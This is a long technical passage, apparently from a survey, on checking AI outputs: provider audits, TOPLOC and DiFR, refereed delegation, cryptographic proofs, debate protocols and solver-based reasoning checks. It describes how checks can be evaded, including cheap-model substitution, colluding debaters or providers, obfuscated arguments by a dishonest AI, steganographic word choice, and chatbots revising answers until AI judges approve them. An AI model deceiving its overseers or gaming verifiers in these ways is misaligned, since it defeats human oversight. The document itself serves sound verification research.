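A provider can make the check more sensitive by supplying evidence from inside the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it processes text. The provider keeps a compact record of the largest ones, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker then runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the provider's record.

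Ong and colleagues reported no errors in their own tests, which covered changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC, with its single fixed threshold, missed smaller changes such as compression. Their version summarises the activations differently and needs 25–75% less data for the same accuracy. It detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from two tokens, because activations can differ even when the tokens match.

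A serious weakness of activation records is that they show only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, run the finished text through the right model once, and hand over a record that passes the check. The seed-based check is harder to cheat because it tests how the provider chose each token.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating saves nothing, since the provider still has to run the expensive model. But by their own figures, processing a finished text is several times faster than generating it, so the provider could still save money.

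*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check text generated by independent machines, which the organisers could not simply trust, for training a reasoning model. Validators could check the TOPLOC records up to 100 times faster than the machines generated the text, and used separate checks for the sampling. They could save more time by checking only a random selection of batches. Operators earned rewards for valid work and paid penalties for invalid work, without knowing which batches the validators would check.

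Such a system can discourage cheating even if it misses most of it. Suppose an operator saves $1 by faking a batch, and the validators check one batch in ten and always recognise a fake. Cheating then loses money on average if the penalty is more than $10.

### Audits of real providers

Customers can use DiFR without the provider's help at temperature 0, because there is no random seed to agree on. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens of output from each. Groq's output was close to that of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's resembled that of a model compressed to 8 bits. Both results were consistent with what the companies advertised.

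Output from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format, with older standing instructions to the model. This probably explains much of the difference, so the result is not evidence that they were cheating.

*token-difr*, a free program based on the method, typically audits a provider for less than $0.02 by checking about 20,000 tokens. Its documentation estimates that using a different model lowers the share of matching tokens by 20% or more, while compressing the right model lowers it by only 1–3%. Harmless errors in converting text back into tokens can also lower it by 1–3%, so this share alone is a poor way to detect compression.

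By default, the program compares each provider with another company, Fireworks, so users have to trust Fireworks. Those who do not want to rely on it can run the model themselves or compare Fireworks with the developer's own service.

A more serious problem is that a dishonest provider could run the right model only when a customer asks for temperature 0. Most ordinary requests use a higher temperature, and checking those requires a shared seed. The conference version of *DiFR* points out that if providers supported shared seeds, a checker could verify any logged request afterwards. But providers have not agreed on a standard way to use seeds.

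Some services also prevent tests at temperature 0. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, requires a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company introduced this rule because many reports of strange test scores turned out to come from incorrect settings. It then found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its models.

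Moonshot responded by releasing a set of tests that compare providers' performance on tasks such as mathematics, reading images and using software tools. The full set took about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each. Such tests help customers who care mainly about quality, but they can't show which model produced a particular answer.

### Who needs the check, and who can run it

Honest providers, as well as suspicious customers, need these checks. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the sampling program from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

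A shared seed could also help a company detect hidden messages. Someone who controlled a model's output could send a secret code by writing "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, and no reader would notice. With a fixed seed, the checker would usually accept only one word at each position, so the output could carry very little hidden information.

Governments may eventually need similar checks to enforce agreements on AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster so that its operator could prove to an inspector that it had not run any undeclared work. The records would also provide evidence for later checks on whether the declared work was done correctly.

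DiFR and TOPLOC both require the checker to have the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can check an open-weight model, but only the developer, or someone the developer trusts with the weights, can check a closed one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes letting customers check a closed model by recomputing selected parts of it inside protected hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that avoid the re-run. However, Pogorelec (2026) puts their overhead at 70–95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

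Customers who have only the text must rely on weaker, statistical evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three unofficial services that claim to provide access to official models. Output from some of their endpoints suggested that the model running was not the one claimed.

A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. Honest providers also alter their output, for example by using undisclosed temperature settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes the two by looking at how the changes are spread across answers. A different setting tends to shift all the answers, whereas occasional substitution leaves most of them normal and makes a few very unusual.

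### Authentic but wrong

A perfect match shows which model produced a text, but not whether the text's reasoning is sound. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398 instead of 408. Running it again with the same seed reproduces every token, including the wrong answer. If the provider had secretly used another model that got 408, the check would have flagged the correct answer as a mismatch.

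Re-running the model can confirm every token of a long chain of thought without testing whether its inferences are valid. It also doesn't show that the written reasoning led to the answer. Researchers investigate that in other ways, such as by sampling the model repeatedly.

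## Checking a long computation without repeating it: disputes, cryptographic proofs and debate

Many people who depend on an AI's answer have neither the model's weights nor the hardware to rerun the model. Computer scientists know several ways to check a long computation with much less work than repeating it. The simplest applies to matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a language model's computing time.

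### Multiplying by a random vector

Suppose a provider claims that the matrix C is the product of A and B. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test this. The checker picks a random column *r* of 0s and 1s and computes A(B*r*) and C*r*, which must be equal if C is right.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider gives C as (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50. If *r* is (1, 1), then B*r* is (11, 15) and A(B*r*) is (41, 93). C*r* is (41, 94), so the checker knows that C is wrong. If *r* is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the checker misses the error, because the column containing the error is multiplied by 0. Two of the four possible choices of *r* expose the error.

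A round misses the errors in C with a probability of at most one half, however many there are. If every number in *r* is fixed except the one that multiplies a wrong entry's column, switching that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two values. After 20 rounds, each with a fresh random column, the chance of missing the errors is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. By the same argument, if the checker draws each number in *r* from a million possible values instead of two, a single round misses the errors with a probability of at most one in a million.

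Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, while a round of checking takes about 3*n*². For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

The provider must not know *r* in advance. A provider who knew it would be (1, 0) could calculate the first column of C correctly and make up the second. The arithmetic also has to be exact. If a computer rounds its results, the two sides will rarely match exactly, and a checker who tolerates small differences will also miss small errors.

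### Finding the step where two providers part

Freivalds' check covers only one matrix multiplication. To check any computation, a customer can pay two providers to run it separately and accept the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee has to find out who is wrong. The customer can be the referee, even with a weak computer. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed this arrangement, called refereed delegation, for ordinary programs.

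Suppose the computation has 1,048,576 steps. The referee asks both providers for the state of the computation (everything in its memory) after step 524,288. If the two states match, the providers parted in the second half, and if not, in the first. Either way, the referee can ignore half of the steps and repeat the process with the rest. If the providers part at step 700,000 and never agree again, the search goes like this:

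| Round | State compared after step | Match? | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 524,289 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 655,361 to 786,432 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 700,000 |

The referee then carries out only step 700,000, starting from the state that both providers accept. At most one of them can have the right result. Each time, the providers can send a hash of their memory instead of the whole memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change at all.

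*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts this method to neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights over many steps. Hashing the weights takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters, which would be slow to do after every step, so the providers save only occasional checkpoints. The referee finds the first checkpoint where their hashes differ, and both providers re-run the steps since the previous checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this until a single training step remains. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the re-running adds less than 6% to the original work. Hashes are so short that a provider can easily send dozens at once, so Verde doesn't search by halving.

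A single training step is still too much for a weak referee to run, so Verde narrows the dispute further. A step is a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications. Each provider sends a hash for every operation, covering its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first hash that differs. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to an earlier hash that both accept. The referee runs the operation only if they agree on everything except the output. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

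### Why the results must match bit for bit

Rounding differences between GPUs would ruin this scheme. Two honest providers with different hardware would get slightly different numbers and therefore different hashes, and the referee would wrongly convict one of them. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that makes every GPU add up each entry of a matrix product in the same order. Different entries can still run in parallel. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than the standard software:

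| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100 with more memory | 98% | 126% (light fine-tuning) |

For the largest of these models, hiring two providers who each take twice as long as usual costs the customer about four times the normal price. These tests used a single GPU and 32-bit numbers. Large models usually need many GPUs and run at lower precision, which RepOps did not yet support.

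The customer is guaranteed the right result if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote requires most providers to be honest. But if both providers submit the same wrong result, no dispute arises and the customer accepts it. If they submit different wrong results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend providers who are unlikely to collude or to fail for the same reason, such as a fault in a shared data centre. The referee also needs the model's starting weights and the training data, so the developer of a closed model would have to trust the referee with them.

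### Proofs that need no second provider

A cryptographic proof lets the customer check an answer without a second provider or the model's weights. The provider (the prover) sends extra data with the answer, and the customer (the verifier) checks this data with a short program. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work for neural networks.

The prover first commits to every number in the computation, including the weights and all intermediate results. A commitment is a short fingerprint that stops the prover from changing the numbers afterwards. The prover can later reveal something about the numbers, with evidence that it matches the commitment.

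Next, the prover has to show that the numbers obey the model's rules. Many of these rules are sums, since each entry in a matrix product is one. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier test a sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17:

1. The prover gives the sums of the first half (8) and the second half (9). The verifier checks that 8 + 9 = 17.
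2. The verifier picks a random number, say 4. The prover uses it to fold the list, taking 1 − 4 = −3 times the first half plus 4 times the second. This turns (3, 5) and (2, 7) into (−1, 13).
3. The verifier never sees the folded list but can work out its sum, which must be −3 × 8 + 4 × 9 = 12.
4. They repeat the process. The prover gives the halves as −1 and 13, which do add up to 12. With the random number 3, the list folds into −2 × −1 + 3 × 13 = 41.
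5. The prover shows that folding the committed list with 4 and 3 really gives 41.

If the prover claims a total of 18 and gives the halves as 8 and 10, the folded list should add up to 16, but it still adds up to 12. The prover then has to lie about the folded list too, and about each shorter list after it, until one number is left and the verifier catches the lie by checking that number against the commitment. A lie can escape only if the verifier picks the one number for which the true and false sums coincide, here 0. Real systems choose from so many numbers that this practically never happens. A list of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

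Some operations in a language model, such as exponentials, are hard to express as sums. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table of inputs and correct outputs, and the prover shows that every input-output pair used in the computation is in the table.

The verifier doesn't have to be present while the prover builds the proof. The prover can calculate the random numbers from a hash of everything sent so far, which makes them unpredictable until the prover has committed to the data. Anyone can then check the finished proof at any time.

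A zero-knowledge proof also hides the private numbers, so the verifier learns only that the claim is true. This matters to companies that want to keep their weights secret. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system without this property and calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal every weight in the model. The system is therefore suitable only for open-weight models.

### How fast the proofs have become

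In 2024, a system called zkLLM produced a cryptographic proof of one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds. In 2025, zkGPT took about 22 seconds for GPT-2, a model roughly a hundredth of that size, but it ran on a CPU instead of a GPU. Arun and colleagues wrote the same year that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

By November 2026 this was out of date. According to Solberg, a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, and a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents to prove. FlashProve, Anthropic's system, has a higher overhead but also hides the weights. The figures in this table come from Solberg and from Xia and colleagues, and the systems ran on different hardware:

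| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens a second | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 tokens a second | 141 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 4.6–8.3 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 tokens a second | 19 MB |

The speeds don't all measure the same thing. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and the decision to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof processes 1,024 tokens of text but checks only the choice of the token that follows them. It does not check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

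Checking a Sable proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, which is reasonable for an auditor. But the proof is 141 megabytes, far too large to send with every chatbot answer. Solberg plans to shrink the proofs by proving that the verifier's program would accept them.

Training still takes much more computation to prove. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of light fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A customer who can find an honest second provider would save a lot of computation by using a system like Verde.

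Some methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all intermediate results but opens only those along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. The method is a spot check, so it can easily miss an error that affects only a few results.

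### What a valid proof covers

Exact proofs can't accommodate rounding that varies from one GPU to another. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider must serve customers that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. A valid proof shows that the whole-number version produced the reply, so customers also need to know how good that version is. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the substitution by proving replies generated by ordinary, unmodified serving software. One of its proofs for a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds.

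The arithmetic inside a proof can also create loopholes. Sable's numbers wrap around to 0 at about 2.1 billion. Hours on a 12-hour clock wrap in the same way, so 9 + 5 = 2, and a checker who looked only at the clock would accept 2 as the sum. To prevent this, Sable also proves that no number in the computation was large enough to wrap. Solberg tested the verifier with forged proofs that relied on wrapping, and it rejected them.

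The trusted base also includes the commitment to the weights. A provider who could choose that commitment could commit to the wrong model and give a valid proof that it produced the answer. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights. Customers must also see the entire prompt, including any hidden instructions from the provider, because the proof applies to the full text the model received.

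### Debate, for steps that need human judgement

All these methods require exact rules for every step. No exact rule can settle whether each clause of a long AI-drafted contract is clear, and paying a lawyer to read every clause of every draft would be very expensive.

Cryptographic proofs don't extend easily to computations that rely on outside judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no single-prover method can efficiently verify every such computation. If the conclusion depends on all the judgements being right, the verifier has to check them all.

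Debate avoids this problem by having a second AI look for mistakes in the first one's work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed how to limit the work required of both the AIs and the human judge. One of its protocols uses the same halving search. An AI called the proposer describes the state of its argument at the halfway point, and an opposing AI, the critic, chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half until one step is left, which a human judges. In another protocol, the proposer writes out the whole argument, the critic points to one step, and the human looks only at that step.

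Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side in a debate can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest side's work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps in the argument, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

This simple version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. For the more realistic case where they don't, the researchers use the example of a review on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that 75% of people would agree that it has this flaw. If the critic objects, human raters judge whether the study has the flaw, and the proposer wins if the share who agree that it does is close enough to 75%.

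Here the number of judgements needed depends on how strongly small errors can affect the conclusion, measured by a number *K*. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion changes by at most *K* points. The number of judgements needed grows with *K*², and in the worst case *K* grows in proportion to the length of the argument.

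A constant number of human judgements can still be enormous. With the figures in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million when *K* is 1. Researchers often choose such figures to keep a proof simple, and the Lean version of this theorem uses different ones. But the protocol has to measure opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point, which no small panel can do. The theorem is better evidence that debate can scale to long arguments than that short ones would need few human judgements.

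Debate also relies on strong assumptions. The AIs must be able to predict accurately how people would judge any step, and a person with enough time must be able to verify the whole argument. The researchers leave open whether debate can work if people consistently misjudge some questions. The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce an honest debater. If the proposer and critic cooperate to deceive the judge, the critic can stay silent about a bad step, just as two dishonest providers can agree on a wrong result.

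Chen and colleagues do without the second AI when no single judgement is decisive. Suppose a conclusion relies on 1,000 human judgements and would still hold if up to 50 of them were wrong. To change the conclusion, an AI would have to falsify at least 51, and a random sample of 100 judgements would include at least one of those more than 99% of the time. Spot checks are bad at finding a single false judgement, but here a single false judgement can't change the conclusion. The AI also has to prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. Asking several raters each question and taking the majority answer could make a less robust conclusion more robust.

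### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out a full argument takes a lot of work: an AI that had written a large program, for example, would have to explain in advance how and why every part works. It would be more efficient to divide the claim into parts and explain only those the critic disputes. But a dishonest AI could exploit this approach. Barnes described this weakness, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020 after it arose in experiments.

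Suppose an AI claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The AI divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so the critic knows that one of the ten claims is false. But to find out which one, the critic would have to locate the factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for such large numbers.

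If the critic guesses, it has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right range. The AI can then divide that range into ten more, which reduces the chance to one in a hundred, so the critic will almost certainly dispute a true statement and lose the debate. Writing out the full argument would prevent this trick, because the AI would have to list far more possible factors than any computer could handle.

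The AI that built an obfuscated argument can't locate the flaw either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use this fact to defeat such arguments. In their protocol, a prover divides the claim into parts, and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on the chosen part until they reach one that a human judges. The prover earns a reward for correctly identifying errors in the estimates, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

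In the example, the estimator can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the original claim has no chance, because it needs all ten to be true. The prover can't find a serious error in these estimates. It can pick a claim at random and say that 90% is too low, which will usually be correct, but the estimate is then off by only 10 percentage points. At the next level, the estimate will usually be off by only 1 point, so the prover earns very little.

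The researchers prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can always limit a dishonest prover's average reward in this way. However, the estimator may need much more power if the prover divides its claims into many parts. The upper bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

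### What the reply assumes

An honest prover must also be able to win. To do so, it must know the right answer to every part of its argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρ*% chance of being wrong, where *ρ* is a limit set in advance.

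If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, someone would have to discredit a quarter of those favourable studies to overturn the claim that most studies find it works. The researchers calculate that *ρ* is 4 in this case. Another argument might be a chain of ten steps that must all be right. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each step has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail. For this argument, *ρ* is 10.

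If the limit is 4, an honest prover with such a chain can lose even though its argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a correct but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. An honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover when an argument is unstable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments.

Stability was hard to define. An earlier version of the paper used a different definition, and its main theorem was wrong. The last three of the six authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof.

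Even stable arguments may give a weak signal for training. If *ρ* is 4 and the debate has ten levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only about one four-millionth of the largest reward available in the last round. Prover-estimator debate is therefore most promising for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence and need few levels of detail. Mathematical proofs are less well suited to it because they are long chains in which every step matters, but a proof assistant can check each step without human judgement.

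## Translating written reasoning into logic: VeriCoT and Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A proof assistant can only check reasoning in its own formal language, but AI systems write most of their reasoning in ordinary prose. One workaround is to have a language model translate each sentence into a logical formula. A program called a solver can then test whether the formulas follow from one another. The solver works by fixed rules and contains no language model, so it is a very different kind of checker from the AI that wrote the prose.

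*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to chains of thought, the reasoning text that models write before their answers. Most of the researchers work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which sells a related service.

### A request for study leave

Suppose a company handbook says that permanent employees with at least two years of service can take study leave. Someone tells a chatbot that Priya has worked there for 30 months and asks whether she can take study leave. The chatbot's chain of thought has four steps:

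| Step | Formula | Support | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya has worked here for 30 months. | months(Priya) = 30 | The question | Yes |
| So Priya has at least two years of service. | years(Priya) ≥ 2 | Common knowledge: a year has 12 months | Yes |
| Permanent employees with at least two years of service can take study leave. | For every *x*, if permanent(*x*) and years(*x*) ≥ 2, then leave(*x*) | The handbook | Yes |
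| So Priya can take study leave. | leave(Priya) | None | No |

VeriCoT goes through the steps in order. A language model writes the formula for each step, reusing names from earlier steps so that "Priya" always means the same person. The solver tests whether the formula follows from what VeriCoT has already established or contradicts it. If it does neither, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, the documents or common knowledge. VeriCoT translates that premise too, and the solver tests the formula again.

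The second step needs such a premise because the solver treats "months" and "years" only as names. Once the model adds that years of service equal months divided by 12, the solver can calculate that Priya has 2.5 years.

At the fourth step, the solver looks for a situation in which everything established so far is true but Priya cannot take leave. It finds one, in which Priya has a temporary contract, so the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion does not contradict what has been established either, since Priya may be permanent. The missing premise is that Priya is a permanent employee, which nobody has stated, so VeriCoT should report the step as "ungrounded". If the question had mentioned a permanent contract, VeriCoT would have added that premise and accepted the step.

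A step can also fail because it contradicts an earlier one, for example by saying that Priya has worked there for less than a year. The language model may also be unable to express a step in the solver's logic, and VeriCoT stops trying to translate it after several attempts.

The main danger is that the language model supplies the missing premise itself. It might treat "Priya is a permanent employee" as common knowledge because many employees are permanent, and the solver would then accept the conclusion. As a safeguard, VeriCoT can ask an AI judge whether each premise is acceptable, but the judge gives a second opinion and does not recompute anything.

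### How well a pass predicts a right answer

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. ProofWriter consists of small collections of artificial facts and rules. BioASQ has biomedical questions with abstracts of research papers as background, and SARA has questions about tax law. The column for failed chains in this table is a calculation from the other figures:

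| Test set | Chains that passed | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, passed chains | Right answers, failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues say that passing VeriCoT's check strongly predicts a correct answer. This is true for ProofWriter, where the sentences are already close to logic. On BioASQ, three-quarters of the chains failed, most often because of an ungrounded step, and the chains that passed were only about 4 percentage points more likely to have the right answer than those that failed.

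These figures measure whether the final answer was right, so they do not show how many of the passed chains contained a bad step, and they give little information about the premises. AI judges found 84–93% of the common-knowledge premises acceptable, depending on the test set. If a chain relied on five such premises, each with an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, all five would be acceptable only 59% of the time.

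Feng and colleagues also showed the model why its chains had failed and let it revise them. On ProofWriter, the share of chains that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of right answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. Among the chains that passed, the share with right answers fell from 94.1% to 90.1%. On the other two datasets, the share of right answers rose by about 1 percentage point.

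### From handbook to verdict

Automated Reasoning checks is a feature of Bedrock, Amazon's service for companies that use AI models in their own products. The feature checks a chatbot's answers against a document such as a staff handbook or a refund policy. Unlike VeriCoT, it translates the document into logical rules once, in advance, so people can review the rules before anyone relies on them.

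A language model first turns the document into variables and rules. The rule on study leave might look like this:

`(=> (and isPermanent (>= serviceMonths 24)) canTakeStudyLeave)`

The arrow means "if … then", so under this rule a permanent employee with 24 or more months of service can take study leave. The service also produces a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from, and reviewers who don't know the notation can read the rules in structured English.

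Suppose the language model had written "more than 24 months" instead. A reviewer could easily miss this in a long list of rules, so the service also generates test scenarios from them. AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), recommends starting with these scenarios. One might describe a permanent employee with exactly 24 months of service who cannot take study leave. Someone from the personnel department would know this is wrong and could have the rule corrected.

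Once the rules are in use, several language models independently translate each question and answer into the rules' variables. If enough of them agree, the solver compares the translation with the rules and returns a verdict:

| What the employee has said | What the chatbot claims | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, 30 months of service | Can take study leave | Valid |
| Permanent, 30 months of service | Cannot take study leave | Invalid |
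| 30 months of service | Can take study leave | Satisfiable: it may be true or false |
| Both permanent and not permanent | Can take study leave | Impossible |
| Permanent, here for "two and a half" | Can take study leave | Translation ambiguous, if the models disagree about the unit |

When the verdict is "satisfiable", the service gives one situation in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. The chatbot could use these to ask whether the employee has a permanent contract.

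A more complicated example, from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* by An, Bayless and colleagues, shows what the solver can add. A park has a low-season price, a discount for seniors, a processing fee, a tax, and credits that visitors can buy for less than their face value. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to get in, and a chatbot says no. Two Claude models from 2025 agreed with the chatbot, calculating a price of $35.75 and dismissing the credits because using them reduces the discount. The solver found that the senior could get in for a total of $35.34 by buying $15 worth of credits for $9, so it returned "satisfiable".

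### What "up to 99%" means

When Amazon made the service generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

Amazon's researchers have published a similar number for a different measure, which they call "soundness" and define as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals. A checker that rejected every answer would therefore score 100%. The first version of their paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), reported soundness of more than 99%, and the later version, by An and colleagues, gives 99.4%.

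The researchers tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, checking each three times. About two-thirds of the answers were correct. The researchers had made most of the incorrect ones by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition. The service wrongly approved an answer in only ten of the 1,689 checks, but it did not approve the answer in 962 of the 1,131 checks of correct answers, or 85%. Overall, 42.4% of its decisions were right, while a checker that approved everything would have scored 67%.

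| Checker | Correct answers approved | Other answers approved | Approved answers that were correct | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Three AI judges who agree | 32.4% | 5.4% | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| One AI judge with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 97.1% |
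| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |

The fourth column is the most useful for someone who receives an approved answer. Approvals by Amazon's service were right 94.4% of the time, only slightly more often than approvals by the AI judges, which approved two to four times as many correct answers. An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that, in a regulated industry, a wrongful approval does more harm than a delay. A company can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to staff, but it would have to do this for most questions.

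Requiring three translations to agree cut wrongful approvals from 27 to 10. If the translations had erred independently, almost none would have remained. One likely reason they didn't is that all three use the same rules, so a mistake in the rules affects every translation in the same way.

A chatbot that can repeatedly revise its answers can apparently get past AI judges far more easily than past a solver. The researchers let a chatbot revise its rejected answers up to ten times in a test that included 14 questions the documents did not answer. By the end, Amazon's service had approved an answer to one of these questions, the three AI judges had approved answers to nine, and each of the other three AI-based methods had approved answers to all 14.

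Human review also helps. The rules in the main test came straight from a language model. In a separate case study, people spent several hours correcting the rules for the airline Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test answers, wrongful approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and the reviewers had already seen about two-thirds of the answers.

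All these results come from Amazon, and the test set is not public. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published tests of the service, so there is no independent confirmation of how it performs on answers that real chatbots get wrong.

### Where the errors go

A solver's verdict is correct only if the formulas mean the same thing as the sentences they translate. A similar problem arises when Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper, but a busy chatbot's output needs new translations continually. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* tells customers who get an unexpected verdict, but are sure of their rules, to look for the cause in the translation. Users therefore have to trust the language models that translate, as well as the rules and the solver.

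In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations that run normally and give the expected verdict but have the wrong meaning, so the verdict alone can't reveal the error. For example, a translation might turn "at least 24 months" into "at most 24 months". A solver that checks only whether any employee could satisfy the rule would return yes for both versions. Of 950 translations by language models, 260 had an error of this kind when compared with a reference translation, though the share may be different elsewhere.

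The researchers trained a language model to spot such errors from the original text and its translation. Given a randomly chosen correct translation and a randomly chosen incorrect one, the model rated the correct one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original did little better than guessing, at 58% in a related test. If a model misreads a sentence, it may misread its own formula in the same way when translating it back.

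Some sentences have no single right translation. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or each read a different one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate meaning. It proposes checking the translation without a language model. A grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand produces the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

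This check was almost always right when it gave a verdict, both on three established sets of reasoning problems and on a new, deliberately difficult one. It abstains when it cannot analyse a sentence fully, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle a typical contract. It also accepts any legitimate reading, including one that the writer of a leave policy did not intend.

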